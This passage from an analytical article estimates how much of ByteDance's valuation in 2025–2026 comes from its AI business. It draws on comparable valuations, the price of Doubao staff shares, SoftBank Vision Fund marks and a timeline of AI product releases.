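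|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 billion | 7% |
| 26 | $104 billion | 19% |
| 50 | $200 billion | 36% |

If investors had given AI no value in March 2025, it would have to be worth roughly the amount in the middle row to explain the whole $105 billion that came from the higher earnings multiple. SoftBank was already including Doubao's potential by then, so AI would have to be worth more than that.

These comparisons are weak. Few Chinese companies do only AI, so investors who want one may overpay, while ByteDance's shares also include a giant advertising business. Kling's new shareholders included Tencent and Alibaba Cloud, which may have wanted a closer relationship with Kling as well as a profit. Competitors are cutting AI video prices, and nobody outside ByteDance knows exactly what its $4 billion includes.

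The value of the other businesses is just as uncertain. If AI is worth $200 billion, investors are paying less than nine times the group's profit for Douyin, TikTok and everything else. If those businesses were valued at Tencent's multiple of about 14, they would be worth more than $558 billion, which would imply a negative value for AI.

### A clue from staff shares

ByteDance does set a separate price for AI, through the Doubao shares it gives to model staff. If those shares track the value of the AI business, comparing their price with that of ordinary staff options puts a limit on AI's contribution:

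1. Between April and August, Doubao shares rose 30% and ordinary options rose by $11.85, from $229.50 to $241.35.
2. If AI caused that whole $11.85 increase, it was worth about $39 of each ordinary share in April, because 30% of $39 is roughly $11.85. If it was worth more, the rest of ByteDance must have lost value.
3. Following the Doubao price backwards and forwards from April puts the AI part at about $30 in October 2025 and $51 in August 2026.

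AI would then account for at most $21, or about half, of the $41 rise in the ordinary price over the whole period. It would make up at most 21% of ByteDance's value, or about $85 billion at the buyback valuation.

This calculation tests ByteDance's own view of AI, not what outsiders would pay. If ByteDance raises the Doubao price faster than the AI business grows in order to keep its researchers, the calculation makes AI's part of the ordinary share look smaller, so the limit is less firm than it seems.

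### Did the value rise when AI products came out?

If AI were the main cause, ByteDance's value should have risen soonest after its AI successes. The record is mixed:

| Period | Prices and fund marks | AI | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | SoftBank's mark surges | Doubao still behind DeepSeek | strong international sales |
| October–December 2025 | ByteDance drags on SoftBank's fund; Capital Today buys at $480 billion | Doubao passes 100 million daily users | US deal signed |
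| January–March 2026 | General Atlantic seeks $550 billion | Seedance 2.0 released | US deal closes |
| April–June 2026 | SoftBank gains $2.2 billion; other fund marks rise | Seedance on sale worldwide | reports of a 70% fall in 2025 profit |
| July–September 2026 | staff price reaches $241.35 | Seedance 2.5 released | reports of lower first-half profit |

SoftBank's Vision Fund provides useful evidence because SoftBank reports the fund's gains and losses every quarter. When SoftBank raised its valuation of ByteDance in early 2025, The Japan Times linked the surge to strong international sales, not AI. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in the last quarter of that year. In the same quarter, ByteDance was among the holdings that held back the fund's results, according to Poddar (2026), in *SoftBank Vision Fund boosted by OpenAI surge as ByteDance and Didi drag*.

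Capital Today's purchase in the same quarter suggests the opposite, since it paid far more than the previous buyback price. SoftBank may have been correcting a valuation that was already high, while Capital Today was competing for a scarce block of shares.

The best evidence that AI raised ByteDance's value comes from the second quarter of 2026. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, named ByteDance's higher value as a source of investment gains, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*. Longport's *SoftBank Group's profits exceeded expectations, boosted by holdings in Intel and ByteDance* put the gain at $2.2 billion. Bloomberg's implied valuation probably rose from $491 billion to $558 billion over the same three months. The US deal was complete by then, while Seedance had just gone on sale worldwide and use of the Doubao models was growing fast.

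But Goto did not say why ByteDance's value had risen, and funds may just have been catching up with the share deals under discussion. Sellers had been asking for a $550 billion valuation since February, when Seedance 2.0 came out. The US deal had closed the month before, too close to the Seedance release to separate the effects of the two.

About 70% of the increase in the staff price came between October 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes both the US deal and Seedance 2.0. The price then rose by only 5% between April and August, while Seedance spread abroad and Doubao began charging for subscriptions.

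Funds' valuations of ByteDance for the end of June were higher despite April's reports of a plunge in 2025 profit, presumably because investors with access to the accounts knew that accounting rules explained most of the drop.

The decline in first-half profit became public in mid-September, too late to affect any of the autumn valuations. Bloomberg's ranking of 16 September probably relied on valuations from the end of June, and 凤凰网科技 reported that the $241.35 buyback price was already circulating in early September. Tech商业 reported that Forbes also estimated Zhang's wealth at $84 billion by 16 September, which matches a 21% stake at the same $400 billion valuation. The November buyback therefore probably didn't cause Forbes to cut its estimate.

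This timing undermines Linda产业笔记's main evidence. Most investors had set their valuations before the half-year results were available, so they were not rewarding ByteDance for spending more after seeing its profit fall. Fund marks for the end of September are the first that could show how investors reacted to those results.
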